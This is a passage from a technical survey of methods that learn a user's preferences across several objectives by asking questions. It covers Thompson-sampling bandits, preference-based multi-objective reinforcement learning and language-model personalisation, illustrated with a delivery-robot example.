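Interactive Thompson sampling (ITS), which three of the same researchers introduced in 2017, applies this idea to the user too. It assumes that utility is linear and keeps one posterior for the arms' mean vectors and another for the user's weights. At each step it draws two samples of all the mean vectors and weights, and finds the arm with the highest utility in each. If the two arms differ, it asks the user to compare them and updates the posterior for the weights. It then pulls the arm from the first sample.

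Suppose that in the robot's first draw, B scores (7.6, 6.3), C scores (5.4, 7.9) and w is 0.3. C's utility is then 7.15 and B's is 6.69. In the second draw, B scores (8.3, 5.8), C scores (4.8, 8.1) and w is 0.5, so B wins by 7.05 to 6.45. If A and D do worse in both draws, the robot asks about B and C and runs C for this delivery. As the posteriors narrow, the two draws have the same winner more often, so the robot asks fewer questions.

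In simulations, ITS had almost as little regret as ordinary Thompson sampling that was given the user's weights from the start. It also did better than an alternative that used the single most probable set of weights. The researchers found that this alternative needed a sensible prior, because without one a few early answers could lead it to put nearly all the weight on one objective, after which it never asked another question.

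### Utilities of any shape

ITS fails if no weights fit the user. The workshop paper by Roijers and colleagues therefore replaces the weights with a Gaussian process, fitted to the user's comparisons with a probit response model. They call the result Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling, or GUTS. The final version appeared in a conference paper by Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*. At each step it does the following:

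1. It draws a possible mean vector for every arm.
2. It removes any arm whose drawn vector is Pareto-dominated.
3. It draws two utility functions from the Gaussian process and finds the favourite arm of each.
4. It asks the user to compare the two favourites' drawn vectors, but only if the favourites differ, their recorded rewards are significantly different, and enough pulls have passed since the last question.
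5. It pulls the first favourite and records the reward.

The workshop version drew the mean vectors twice, as ITS does, which leads to needless questions. Even if w were already known to be exactly 0.41, uncertainty about the scores could make B the best arm in one draw and C the best in the other. The program would then ask the user a question whose answer revealed nothing new about w. In a test with five arms, drawing the vectors once led to fewer questions without affecting regret.

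Step 2 prunes every arm that is dominated in the current draw, so GUTS never pulls these arms or asks the user about them. Zintgraf and colleagues' virtual comparisons, by contrast, only encourage a Gaussian process to favour higher scores.

The significance check uses Hotelling's T² test, which extends Student's t-test to vectors. If both arms have been pulled n times, the test statistic is

T² = (n/2) dᵀS⁻¹d

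where d is the difference between their average reward vectors and S is the pooled covariance of the rewards. Roijers and colleagues set the significance threshold at 0.01. If each of the robot's scores varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 and the averages match the true values, B and C need about 40 deliveries each to pass the test, but A and D need only seven. So the robot would start with stark contrasts and leave close comparisons until it knew more. The test assumes normally distributed rewards, so other rewards need a different test or none.

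The last condition is a cool-down, which represents a busy user. With a cool-down of 5, the learner must make at least five pulls without a question after each question it asks.

### An arm that no weights can select

Roijers and colleagues tested GUTS on a problem with five arms and a user whose utility is 6.25 times the product of the two objectives.

| Arm's mean vector | User's utility | Linear utility at weight w on the first objective |
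|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | 1 | 0.4 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5625 | 0.9 − 0.8w |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5625 | 0.1 + 0.8w |
| (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.8 − 0.8w |
| (0.8, 0) | 0 | 0.8w |

The user's favourite is (0.4, 0.4), but for any w, either (0.1, 0.9) or (0.9, 0.1) has a linear utility of at least 0.5. A linear learner given the means will therefore always choose one of those two and lose 0.4375 per pull, or about 219 over 500 pulls. Asking the user questions won't help, because no w is consistent with correct answers. Preferring (0.4, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.9) implies that w is above 0.625, and preferring it to (0.9, 0.1) implies that w is below 0.375.

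As expected, ITS did not achieve sub-linear regret on this problem, but GUTS did with every cool-down tested. Without a cool-down, its regret was close to that of Thompson sampling given the user's utility function. In the conference paper, GUTS also handled a version based on organic farming, where the rewards are counts of two pest-eating insect species and the utility is the smaller of the two means. Even without a cool-down, it required fewer questions than ITS.

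The example depends on how regret is defined. The definition applies the utility function to one arm's mean at a time, so it doesn't count the gain from alternating between arms. Alternating between (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which has a utility of 1.56, higher than that of the best single arm. Roijers and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The measure suits neither a user who cares about the average over many pulls nor one who judges every individual outcome.

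### Fewer questions, more regret

The main experiments used random problems with 20 arms and two objectives and simulated users whose utilities were random cubic polynomials. The table compares GUTS after 500 pulls with Thompson sampling that knew the user's utility function. It gives the number of questions as a percentage of the number GUTS asked with no cool-down.

| Cool-down | Extra regret, workshop paper | Questions, workshop paper | Extra regret, conference paper | Questions, conference paper |
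|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 100% | not reported at 500 pulls | 100% |
| 5 | 29.8% | 42.8% | 18.6% | 78.9% |
| 10 | 36.0% | 25.9% | 25.3% | 64.1% |
| 20 | 41.2% | 14.6% | 38.8% | 45.4% |

The workshop figures are averages over only five random problems, and the conference figures over 30. In the workshop paper, a cool-down of 20 cut the number of questions by 85% and raised regret by about 21% compared with no cool-down. Roijers and colleagues suggest that each question is more useful after a longer gap because GUTS has learned more about the arms by then. The disadvantage of not knowing the user's utility also shrinks over time. The conference paper reports that after 1,500 pulls, GUTS without a cool-down had only 5.8% more regret than the learner that knew it.

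A cool-down of 20 allows at most 23 questions in 500 pulls. If the question counts are also for 500 pulls, GUTS without a cool-down asked at most about 160 questions in the workshop experiment and about 50 in the conference one. Fifty questions is a much more realistic number for a person to answer. The cool-down may save fewer questions in the conference version because drawing the mean vectors only once already removes many of them.

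Roijers and colleagues tested GUTS with two, four and six objectives and a cool-down of 10. With more objectives, GUTS fell further behind the learner that knew the utility function, because GUTS had to learn a function with more inputs. With six objectives, even the learner that knew the function had widely varying results. In some runs, the utility function was steeper around a worse arm than around the best one, which magnified small errors in the worse arm's estimated scores. The significance test saved a few questions without increasing regret.

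### When the simulated user makes mistakes

Roijers and colleagues also varied the random error in the user's judgements, using errors of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 on utilities that ranged from about 1 for the worst arm to 5 for the best. If these numbers are standard deviations, a user comparing two arms whose utilities differ by 1 almost never picks the wrong one at 0.1, but does so 8% of the time at 0.5 and 24% at 1.0.

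The two lower levels gave very similar results. In 3 of the workshop paper's 20 runs at the highest level, GUTS suddenly began to choose a worse arm more often after a series of wrong answers. Its uncertainty also increased and it asked more questions, which helped two of these runs return to the best arm before the end. In the third run, the change came too late to tell whether it would have recovered.

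The workshop paper concluded that GUTS was robust to different levels of noise. The conference paper, however, reports that many runs went wrong at the highest noise level, mentions only one that recovered, and calls GUTS unstable when there is too much noise. In both papers the errors were independent, so the tests don't cover a user who keeps making the same mistake.

### Planning when to ask

A fixed cool-down spaces out the questions, whether or not they would be useful at the time. In *Interactively Learning the User’s Utility for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) instead have the program plan when to ask. It gets a fixed number of pulls and a separate fixed number of questions, then recommends one arm. Only that recommendation is scored, so bad pulls aren't penalized. This setup would suit a robot that learns on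 a test track.

Their method, Monte-Carlo Bayesian Utility Learning, assumes linear utility. It keeps a large collection of possible weights and updates their probabilities after each answer. Before each step, it draws an imaginary bandit and an imaginary user from its current beliefs. It then simulates different orders of pulls and questions until both budgets run out, and checks whether it would have recommended the imaginary user's best arm. After many simulations, it takes the action, a pull or a question, that most often led to the right recommendation. Reymond and colleagues report that this found the best arm significantly more often than asking at fixed intervals. The number of possible weights it needs grows exponentially with the number of objectives, so the method takes a lot of computation when there are many.

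### Bandits with regret guarantees

Neither GUTS paper proves a limit on regret, because Gaussian processes make the analysis difficult. Recent papers do. Park, Ann and Oh (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Multi-Objective Linear Contextual Bandit*, prove that their algorithm's Pareto regret, which measures how far the chosen arms are from the Pareto front, grows roughly with √T. This does not limit how much a particular user loses. If the robot always ran D, its Pareto regret would be zero, but a user with w = 0.5 would lose 2 on every delivery.

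Cao and colleagues' 2025 paper measures regret by the user's own utility, which it assumes is linear. In its easier setting, the user reveals their weights on the objectives after each pull, with some random variation. The program averages these weights and adds a bonus to each arm's estimated scores, with larger bonuses for arms it has rarely tried. The program's regret grows with log T, and the error in the estimated weights adds only a constant. But users have to state their weights, which they are bad at.

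In the harder setting, the user rates each arm on every objective and also gives an overall rating, as in a hotel review. The program infers the weights from how the overall rating depends on the others. Unusually, choosing good arms conflicts with learning the weights, because good arms reveal less about them than bad ones. Small day-to-day changes in the user's weights affect the overall rating of an arm at (0.8, 0.8) four times as much as that of an arm at (0.2, 0.2). The program compensates by counting the squared error for the worse arm 16 times as heavily. It also adds a second bonus to arms that would help it learn the user's weights. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret grows with √T, so 100 times as many pulls lead to about ten times as much regret.

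Cao, Shi and Shroff (2026), in *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries*, also use information that users volunteer. Someone who asks for a "cheap and clean hotel" has ranked price first and cleanliness second. The paper assumes that users pick their first objective with probability proportional to exp(weight), then pick the next from those remaining in the same way. If the weights are 2 for price, 1 for cleanliness and 0 for location, the user will ask for "cheap and clean" 49% of the time.

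Weights of 3, 2 and 1 would give the same probabilities, but they can change which hotel is best. Suppose one hotel scores 0.9 on price, 0.2 on cleanliness and 0.2 on location, and another scores 0.6 on all three. With weights of 2, 1 and 0, the first hotel wins by 2.0 to 1.8. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the second wins by 3.6 to 3.3. Cao and colleagues prove that a program that learns the weights only from such rankings can therefore have linear regret. The problem would disappear if the program were given the sum of the weights, but their model leaves that sum unknown.

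Their algorithm, MO-PQUCB, uses the rankings to estimate how the weights differ from one another and the overall ratings to fix their level. Its total regret for N users grows with N√(T log T), compared with N√T log T for the 2025 algorithm. At 20,000 rounds, the difference is a factor of about 3, ignoring constants. But the constants are large. The proof applies only after C₀ log T rounds, where

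C₀ = 2D(16e²ᴮ + 8)²

D is the number of objectives and B is the largest possible weight. Even with two objectives and weights of at most 1, C₀ is about 64,000, so the guarantee applies only after more than 600,000 rounds. The longest experiments in the paper ran for 20,000 rounds. The algorithm may work well much earlier, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The experiments do suggest that it works earlier. Cao and colleagues simulated users from hotel and beer reviews, and MO-PQUCB had less regret than seven other algorithms, including the 2025 one. In another test, one language model simulated the user's written requests and a second turned them into rankings. The users volunteered a ranking in every round. Cao and colleagues note that rankings can be less frequent, but their number must still grow in proportion to T for the same bound to hold. That many rankings may be realistic for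 someone who types a request at every visit, but would be far too many for the robot's user.

Some of these rankings will be wrong, for example because the language model misunderstood the request. Cao and colleagues prove that once about half of the rankings have their objectives scrambled, no method can reliably recover the weights from rankings alone. Below that level, their robust version can correct each ranking separately, but it penalises corrections so that it uses them only for rankings that fit badly. If a fraction ε of the rankings is wrong, the regret bound gains a term of N√(εT) log T. In a test with 20% of rankings scrambled, the robust version still had the lowest regret.

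None of these bounds covers the user who prefers (0.4, 0.4), because they all assume linear utility. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Astudillo et al., 2025) extends Thompson sampling to preference comparisons with several objectives, and tests it on simulated tasks such as fitting an exoskeleton to its wearer. The paper proves that its algorithm is asymptotically consistent, meaning it gets the right answer in the limit of unlimited data. This is much weaker than a regret bound, because it doesn't limit how much the user loses during learning.

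## Asking while training policies in sequential tasks and language models

The delivery robot's four policies were ready to run before the bandit programs first queried the user. An agent that also has to learn its policies takes much longer to get reliable scores. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) trained their agent for a million steps on benchmark tasks, and a policy's value vector can change throughout such training.

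Suppose C has finished training at (5, 8), but B is half trained and scores (6, 5) instead of its eventual (8, 6). A user with w = 0.5 will prefer C for now. As with noisy scores, the program has to store each answer together with the values it showed the user. Otherwise, it would later infer from this answer that w is below 0.4 and stop training B, the policy this user would eventually want.

Early questions may also concern behaviour that the finished policy will never show. If an untrained robot drives into a hedge on one run and a pond on another, the user's choice between those runs hardly helps decide between B and C. Lin and colleagues found something similar at Instagram, where models fitted to poor options did little better than chance on good ones.

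The program needs fewer answers from the user if a designer has already programmed rewards for speed and safety, because it only has to learn the weights w. If nobody can write down a reward for, say, driving considerately, the program has to learn a function that scores every action in every situation.

Several methods keep the first problem separate from training. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang and colleagues (2024) train one policy that takes the weights as an input, freeze it, and then infer the weights from a person's demonstrations, comparisons or spoken instructions. *AMOR* (2025) also leaves the weights adjustable after training, because retraining a robot for every new setting is slow. In *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)*, Liu, Kong and Zhang (2026) use a language model to write the separate reward functions and fit only the weights to human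 preferences.

### Steering training with the answers

In *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Guo (2024) assume the objectives are known and ask the user about them during training. Their program begins with a seeding stage that trains a range of policies without user input, each for a different weighting of the objectives. This gives the user reasonable policies to compare from the first question.

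In each later round, the user compares two policies. The program fits a Gaussian process to the answers, using the probit response model, and gives every policy a score of

μ + βσ

where μ is its estimated utility, σ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and β is a positive number that sets how much the program favours uncertain policies. It treats the weights behind the highest-scoring policies as promising. It then generates evenly spaced weights and moves each one towards the nearest promising weight w*:

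new w = w + η(w* − w)

Suppose that, for the robot, the only promising weight is 0.5 and η is 0.5. The evenly spaced weights 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 become 0.25, 0.375, 0.5, 0.625 and 0.75. With the original weights, D, C and B would each have been trained once and A twice. With the new ones, C and B are each trained twice, A once and D not at all.

About a fifth of the next population uses these shifted weights. The rest are the highest-scoring policies, which keep their weights. Li and Guo added the shifted weights because training with the promising weights alone tended to get stuck on mediocre policies.

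The Gaussian process can represent a user who likes E (6.5, 6.9) best, but training with weighted sums doesn't optimize for E. Li and Guo say that other ways of combining the objectives would also work in their framework, so this is a limitation of the version they describe in detail.

They published videos of the resulting policies for simulated swimming and walking robots, with one policy for users who prefer speed and another for those who prefer to save energy. These preferences are fairly easy to satisfy because they lie towards the ends of the front. A user who wants a particular compromise would be a harder test.

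The 2026 conference paper of the same title adds a simulated four-legged robot. It reports that comparing pairs of behaviours led to running that was more natural and energy-efficient and matched human preferences better than existing methods did. One of its examples is "running like a dog", which would be hard to specify as a target for speed or energy use. The paper also compares the method with eight others on seven simulated robot tasks and on designing a system of linked microgrids.

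### Learning the objectives themselves

When the rewards are unknown, the usual method is to show a teacher two short segments of behaviour and ask which is better. The teacher may be a person or a program. A neural network predicts a reward for each action in each situation. The sum of these rewards over a segment takes the place of utility in the logistic response model, known here as the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

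L = −average of ln P(the teacher's answer)

The teacher's answer adds 0.11 to the loss if the network assigned it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the network assigned it 0.1. The agent then uses the predicted rewards in place of programmed ones.

A single reward of this kind hides the trade-offs. If one teacher always prefers the faster segment and another the safer one, the network can only average their answers. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) instead learned a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations, then used comparisons to learn the weights between these functions while training the agent. The experiments used small grid worlds and simulated answers.

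The weakness of this approach is that the reward functions stay fixed after the demonstrations. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried MORAL on a simulated hopping robot, and its returns rose until midway through training, then steadily fell. They attribute the decline to the agent reaching situations where the fixed rewards were no longer reliable.

### Comparisons for a given set of weights

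Mu and colleagues learn all the objectives from comparisons by attaching a weight vector to every question. The teacher sees two segments and a set of weights, such as 75% on speed and 25% on safety. They then choose the segment that is better for those weights, or call the two equal. The network now predicts a vector of rewards, and its probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 to segment 0 is

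P(1 over 0, given w) = exp(w·R̂₁) / (exp(w·R̂₀) + exp(w·R̂₁))

where R̂ is the discounted sum of the reward vectors over the segment. The loss is otherwise the same.

Varying the weights lets the program separate the objectives. Suppose one segment is 3 points better than another on speed and 2 points worse on safety. With equal weights, its advantage in utility is 0.5. A segment that was 4 points better on speed and 3 points worse on safety would have the same advantage, so questions with equal weights could not distinguish the two cases. With 75% of the weight on speed, the advantages are 1.75 and 2.25.

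Mu and colleagues prove that a teacher's correct answers to all such questions are enough to find every policy on a convex Pareto front. For a front of any shape, asking about one objective at a time is enough. For example, B is faster than E but less safe, so neither dominates the other and the program keeps both.

In each round of feedback, the program asked for 3,000 answers, one for each of 300 pairs of segments under each of ten weight vectors. A person taking ten seconds per answer would need more than eight hours for one round. Mu and colleagues instead used a scripted teacher, a program that calculated each answer from the task's true rewards.

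They compared the result with that of the same learning algorithm given the true rewards, averaging over five runs. They measured expected utility, which is the average utility over random weights, and hypervolume, which is the size of the region of outcomes that the learned policies dominate, measured from a bad reference point.

| Task | Objectives | Expected utility with learned rewards | Hypervolume with learned rewards |
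|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine collecting treasure | 2 | Similar | Not discussed |
| Choosing fruit by its nutrients | 6 | Similar | Higher |
| Gathering gold and gems | 3 | Close to the best possible | Less favourable |
| Charging an energy store | 2 | Higher | Similar |
| Driving on a three-lane motorway | 3 | Higher | Higher |

Surprisingly, learned rewards could do better than the true ones. Mu and colleagues suggest that preferences guide learning more flexibly. But the scripted teacher used the true rewards to work out its answers, so its answers contained no extra information about the goal. The learned rewards may just have been easier for the algorithm to optimise.

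A real teacher would also have to judge what somebody with 75% of their weight on speed would want, which is hardly easier than stating one's own weights. After training, the user still has to choose the weights for the policy they will use.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* uses simpler questions. People name, in their own words, the qualities that matter in a robot's behaviour and say which of two examples is better on each. The system learns a reward for each quality and trains a policy that can pursue a requested combination of qualities.

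### One reward model per teacher

Different objectives may also need different teachers. Adikari and colleagues point out that an ordinary operator can see whether a robot has grasped an object, but that judging long-term wear takes an expert. LEMUR therefore learns a separate reward model from each teacher's comparisons.

Before asking any questions, the agent explores and is rewarded for reaching situations unlike those it has seen. This gives the teachers varied behaviour to compare. The program then alternates between collecting answers, updating the reward models and training a set of policies, each of which weights the teachers differently. The policies learn partly from stored experience, so the program recalculates all the stored rewards after each update to keep the agent from learning from outdated ones.

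In the standard version, each teacher has a known profile of weights over the environment's hidden rewards. For each question, the program draws weights that vary slightly around this profile, for the same reason Mu and colleagues vary theirs. No real teacher could supply an exact profile, but Adikari and colleagues report that LEMUR still found effective compromises with ordinary reward models that don't use one.

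The main tests of LEMUR used two scripted teachers with conflicting aims, such as running fast and saving energy. By default, LEMUR asked each teacher 3,900 questions. On a simulated running robot, 260 questions per teacher produced adequate policies, though more questions gave better results. Performance remained reasonable when the researchers reversed up to 15% of the answers.

The table compares its hypervolume with that of Mu and colleagues' method, which Adikari and colleagues ran with the same number of policies. The figures after ± show the variation between runs.

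| Task | LEMUR | Mu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft (×10⁴) | 1.10 ± 0.03 | 1.09 ± 0.06 |
| Hopping robot (×10⁶) | 3.67 ± 0.28 | 2.27 ± 0.03 |
| Running robot (×10⁷) | 4.86 ± 0.13 | 4.90 ± 0.12 |
| Closing a drawer (×10⁶) | 2.40 ± 0.97 | 3.03 ± 2.25 |

LEMUR is clearly ahead only on the hopping robot. Its advantage looks larger in the learning curves, which show each teacher's return from whichever policy in the set suits that teacher best. A set with one very fast policy and one very economical policy would do well on both curves even if it contained no good compromise. This measure is fair to teachers who can each run their own policy, but not to two people who share a robot. It also disadvantages methods that learn only one policy. One of these was the method from *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It aims for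 a fair balance between the objectives, and Siddique and colleagues (2026) tested it with synthetic teachers who made various kinds of mistakes.

Adikari and colleagues also acted as teachers themselves, one preferring fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each compared 200 pairs of short videos in under 30 minutes, and LEMUR learned a policy that visibly balanced the two styles. At that speed, 3,900 comparisons would take up to about ten hours. Because the teachers knew the method and had instructions about what to prefer, the test shows only that human answers can work. They call for a larger study with independent participants.

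### What comparisons cannot reveal

The methods above ask under particular weights or use a separate teacher for each objective. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, examine what a program can learn from one person without either aid. The person sees two runs and says that the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they cannot be compared. The last answer means that the objectives conflict and the person is unwilling to settle the conflict. Researchers usually discard such answers, but Drago and colleagues use them as evidence of where the objectives conflict.

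In their model, each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to exp(score). Let δ be the list of differences in utility between the two runs, with one number for each of the d objectives. The scores are

first better: (sum of δ) / 2
second better: −(sum of δ) / 2
equal: α
cannot compare: γ√d × (standard deviation of δ) + β

The numbers α and β set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ sets how strongly they react to conflict.

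Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, and the robot's scores are used as utilities. B is 3 points better than C on speed and 2 points worse on safety, so the differences sum to 1 and have a standard deviation of 2.5. The probability of "cannot compare" is 60%, against 17% for "B is better". If B is instead compared with a run at (7, 5), it is one point better on both objectives, so the standard deviation is zero and "B is better" becomes the most likely answer, at 47%.

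The model uses only the sum and the standard deviation, so it cannot distinguish between two lists of differences that share both. With three objectives, for example, a gain of 2 on one and a loss of 1 on each of the others has the same sum (0) and standard deviation as a gain of 1.73 on one, a loss of 1.73 on another and no change on the third. Drago and colleagues prove that, as a result, infinitely many reward functions produce exactly the same answers when there are three or more conflicting objectives, so asking more questions cannot distinguish between them.

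With two objectives, the program can recover everything about the rewards except which objective is which and how strongly they conflict. It can't measure the strength of the conflict because every probability stays the same if the gap between the objectives doubles and γ halves.

The sum of the utilities is identifiable for any number of objectives, so the program can find the policy that maximises it. Policies for nearly equal weights are also guaranteed to be on the true Pareto front. With two objectives, this guarantee covers every policy that the program finds with positive weights. With three, it weakens as the weights become more unequal. In the worst case, another policy could be better on all three objectives by up to a quarter of the largest range of any objective. With four or more, only the guarantee for nearly equal weights remains.

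Fitting the model is also difficult because the loss is not convex. If a person says that two runs cannot be compared, they would say the same with the runs in the opposite order, so differences of δ and −δ explain the answer equally well. A convex loss would be no higher at zero, halfway between them, than at δ or −δ. But at zero the runs are equal, so "cannot compare" should be unlikely and the loss should be higher. Drago and colleagues prove that every model that meets their basic requirements has this problem when there are several objectives, so a standard search can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. They give a procedure that avoids this for two objectives, but leave three or more as an open problem.

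If the search finds the best solution, their bound on the error in the predicted answers shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving the bound takes four times as many answers. If the search stops early, the bound gains a term that depends on how often people answer "cannot compare" and doesn't shrink with more data. The paper illustrates these theoretical results on a small grid world and has no data from human users. A user who can't compare B and C has revealed a conflict between speed and safety, but somebody still has to decide which policy the robot will run.

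### Fitting a language model to one user

A language model can learn its objectives from thousands of earlier users and ask a new user only about the weights. The underlying assumption is that the utility of a reply y to a request x for user i is

uᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ·φ(x, y)

where φ is a list of reward scores that all users share and wᵢ is the user's own list of weights. The system first fits φ and the earlier users' weights to a large collection of comparisons. It then keeps φ fixed and fits only the new user's weights, with the same cross-entropy loss as before.

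Suppose the shared scores measure detail and warmth, with weights w₁ and w₂, although learned scores rarely have such clear meanings. A new user prefers a reply that is 2 points more detailed but 1 point less warm than the alternative. This suggests that 2w₁ − w₂ is positive. If they next accept a loss of 2 points of warmth for 1 point of detail, w₁ is probably more than twice w₂. The system can then generate several replies to the user's next request and choose the one with the highest weighted score, without retraining the language model. The user compares replies that the model can already produce.

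Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They report that about ten answers are enough to estimate a new user's weights. They tested the method with simulated and real users, and the real users preferred the personalised replies to GPT-4o's default replies 67% of the time. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models, so the size of this gain may not hold for current models. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also represents each user by weights on shared reward functions, so a few examples can be enough for a new user.

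A few answers are enough only if earlier users cared about the same things as the new user. If the new user wants replies that a child could read aloud, and none of the shared scores reflects this, no choice of weights will express it. Further comparisons would only move the weights towards the closest substitute, and the system would have to learn a new score to do better.

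## What to show the user and what to ask

A program that questions a user must choose what to show them and what kind of answer to ask for. The delivery robot's user could see a policy's two scores, a video of one delivery, several videos or a description in words. They could then compare the policy with another, rank it among several, accept or reject it, rate it, set a new target or explain what they dislike about it.

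Most of the methods so far have the user choose the better of two options. Le and Haddawy defend this approach in *Incremental Constraint-Based Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Functions*, arguing that people can choose between two films more easily than describe their taste in directors.

### How much an answer can tell

One bit of information halves a set of equally likely possibilities. A question with m possible answers yields at most log₂ m bits, and it yields that much only if all m answers were equally likely beforehand. The table assumes that the user has linear utility and makes no mistakes.

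| What the user does | What it implies about w | Most information | Burden on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two | w·(V − V′) > 0 | 1 bit | Little per question, but many questions |
| Picks the best of n | The same inequality against each other option | log₂ n bits | n options to judge |
| Ranks n | The same inequality for each neighbouring pair in the list | log₂ n! bits | n options to judge and put in order |
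| Accepts or rejects | w·V is above or below a threshold t | 1 bit | One option to judge, but against an unstated standard |
| Rates on m levels | w·V lies between two cut-offs | log₂ m bits | A scale to use consistently |
| Sets a target for each objective | No fixed inequality | log₂ of the number of possible targets | Numbers to choose |
| Explains in words | Depends on the interpretation | No fixed limit | A message to write |

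For users who make mistakes, each inequality becomes a probability. The logistic model covers picking the best of n in the same way as a choice between two, with each option chosen in proportion to exp(c·u(V)). A ranking is a series of such picks from the options that remain, so the program multiplies their probabilities. The probability of accepting V is

1 / (1 + exp(−c(u(V) − t)))

and the probability of giving it rating j is

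Φ((tⱼ − u(V)) / σ) − Φ((tⱼ₋₁ − u(V)) / σ)

where tⱼ₋₁ and tⱼ are the cut-offs on either side of that rating. The program has to estimate these thresholds as well as the utility, whereas comparisons have no threshold.

*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), in which people ranked robot behaviours, treats each ranking as separate pairwise comparisons. This is simple, but it makes the program slightly too confident. Three separate comparisons have eight possible outcomes (3 bits), while a ranking of three options has only six (2.58 bits). A ranking excludes the two cyclic outcomes, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

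A comparison can also yield a simple inequality when the utility isn't linear. Le and Haddawy allow objectives to interact, so the robot's utility could be k₁ × speed + k₂ × safety + k₁₂ × speed × safety. "B over C" then implies 3k₁ − 2k₂ + 8k₁₂ > 0. The disadvantage is that the number of coefficients grows from three for two objectives to 1,023 for ten.

An answer's maximum information can far exceed what the program needs. The robot's four policies have 24 possible rankings, so a ranking can carry up to 4.6 bits. But as w rises from 0 to 1, pairs of policies swap places at only six points, so a user with linear utility can give only seven of those rankings. Their ranking therefore carries at most 2.8 bits, and two well-chosen comparisons are enough to identify their best policy. Any of the other 17 rankings would warn the program that the user's utility may not be linear. For example, the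 user whose utility is the smaller of safety and 1.5 times speed would rank the policies C, B, A, D, which no weight can produce.

Users can also show how strong a preference is. Jansen, Blocher and colleagues (2021), in *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences*, measure this either by asking the user to choose a label from a fixed list or by timing the user's answer. If the robot's user says that B is much better than C but only slightly better than A, they must prefer A to C, so the program doesn't need to ask. Response times require no extra effort from the user, but they only work if people decide faster when their preference is stronger. An interruption, such as a phone call, would also make a user appear nearly indifferent.

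### Why one run of each policy misleads

Suppose an erratic policy scores (10, 10) on half of its deliveries and (0, 0) on the rest, for an average of (5, 5), while a steady policy scores (6, 6) every time. If the program shows the user one random delivery from each, the user will pick the erratic policy half the time. The same would happen if the steady policy scored (4, 4), which is below the erratic policy's average. Repeating the question therefore can't show which policy the user would rather have.

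A program that knows the scores of the deliveries it showed can still use the answers to learn about w, as the methods that compare short segments do, but it can't treat the answers as judgments of the policies. In this example, the answers don't help it learn about w either, because one delivery is always better on both objectives.

Showing more deliveries helps the user judge a policy's average performance but can still miss rare events. If a policy crashes once in 1,000 deliveries, a random sample of 100 will contain no crash about 90% of the time. A user who cares only about crashes would then have no reason to prefer a safer policy.

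### A few runs with weights

*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the random sample with a small set of runs, each with a percentage. In its example, driving to the airport takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and three hours when there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour. With k objectives, the set needs at most k + 1 runs, all of which the policy must be able to produce. Their average, weighted by these percentages, exactly equals the policy's value vector. So if one objective counts crashes and the policy can crash, the set must include a run with a crash.

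Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that such a set exists. A policy's value vector is the average of the returns of all its possible runs, weighted by their probabilities p. Take any k + 2 of these runs, with returns Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on, and find numbers c₁, c₂, … that are not all zero and satisfy

c₁Φ₁ + c₂Φ₂ + … = 0 and c₁ + c₂ + … = 0

Such numbers always exist, because there are k + 1 equations (one for each objective and one for the sum) and k + 2 unknowns. Changing each weight from pᵢ to pᵢ − tcᵢ keeps the average and the total weight the same for any t. We increase t from zero until one of the weights reaches zero, then drop that run. We repeat this until only k + 1 runs are left.

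Suppose that the speed of B's deliveries depends on whether the street is clear, and their safety on whether the road is dry.

| Delivery | Speed and safety | True probability | Weight in set 1 | Weight in set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, dry | (10, 8) | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Clear, wet | (10, 4) | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Busy, dry | (5, 8) | 20% | 40% | dropped |
| Busy, wet | (5, 4) | 20% | dropped | 40% |

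The average is (8, 6) in all three columns. The numbers c are 1, −1, −1 and 1, since (10, 8) − (10, 4) − (5, 8) + (5, 4) = (0, 0). Setting t to 0.2 gives set 1, and reversing the signs of c gives set 2.

Listing every run is impossible for long tasks. With ten possible situations at each of 20 steps, there could be 10²⁰ runs. Shao and colleagues therefore build the set one step at a time:

1. List the situations that could follow the first step. For each of these beginnings, add the rewards so far to the average rewards the policy would earn from there. The weighted average of these totals is the policy's value vector.
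2. If there are more than k + 1 beginnings, use Carathéodory's method to reduce them.
3. Extend each remaining beginning by every situation that could come next, and multiply its weight by the probability of that situation.
4. Reduce the list again, and continue until the runs are complete.

If the robot learns about the street first, the beginnings are "clear", with an expected total of (10, 6), and "busy", with (5, 6). Adding the weather makes four runs, which the program reduces to three. In the 20-step task with two objectives, the program would never have to handle more than 30 beginnings at once. It needs to know, or first estimate, the probabilities of what happens next.

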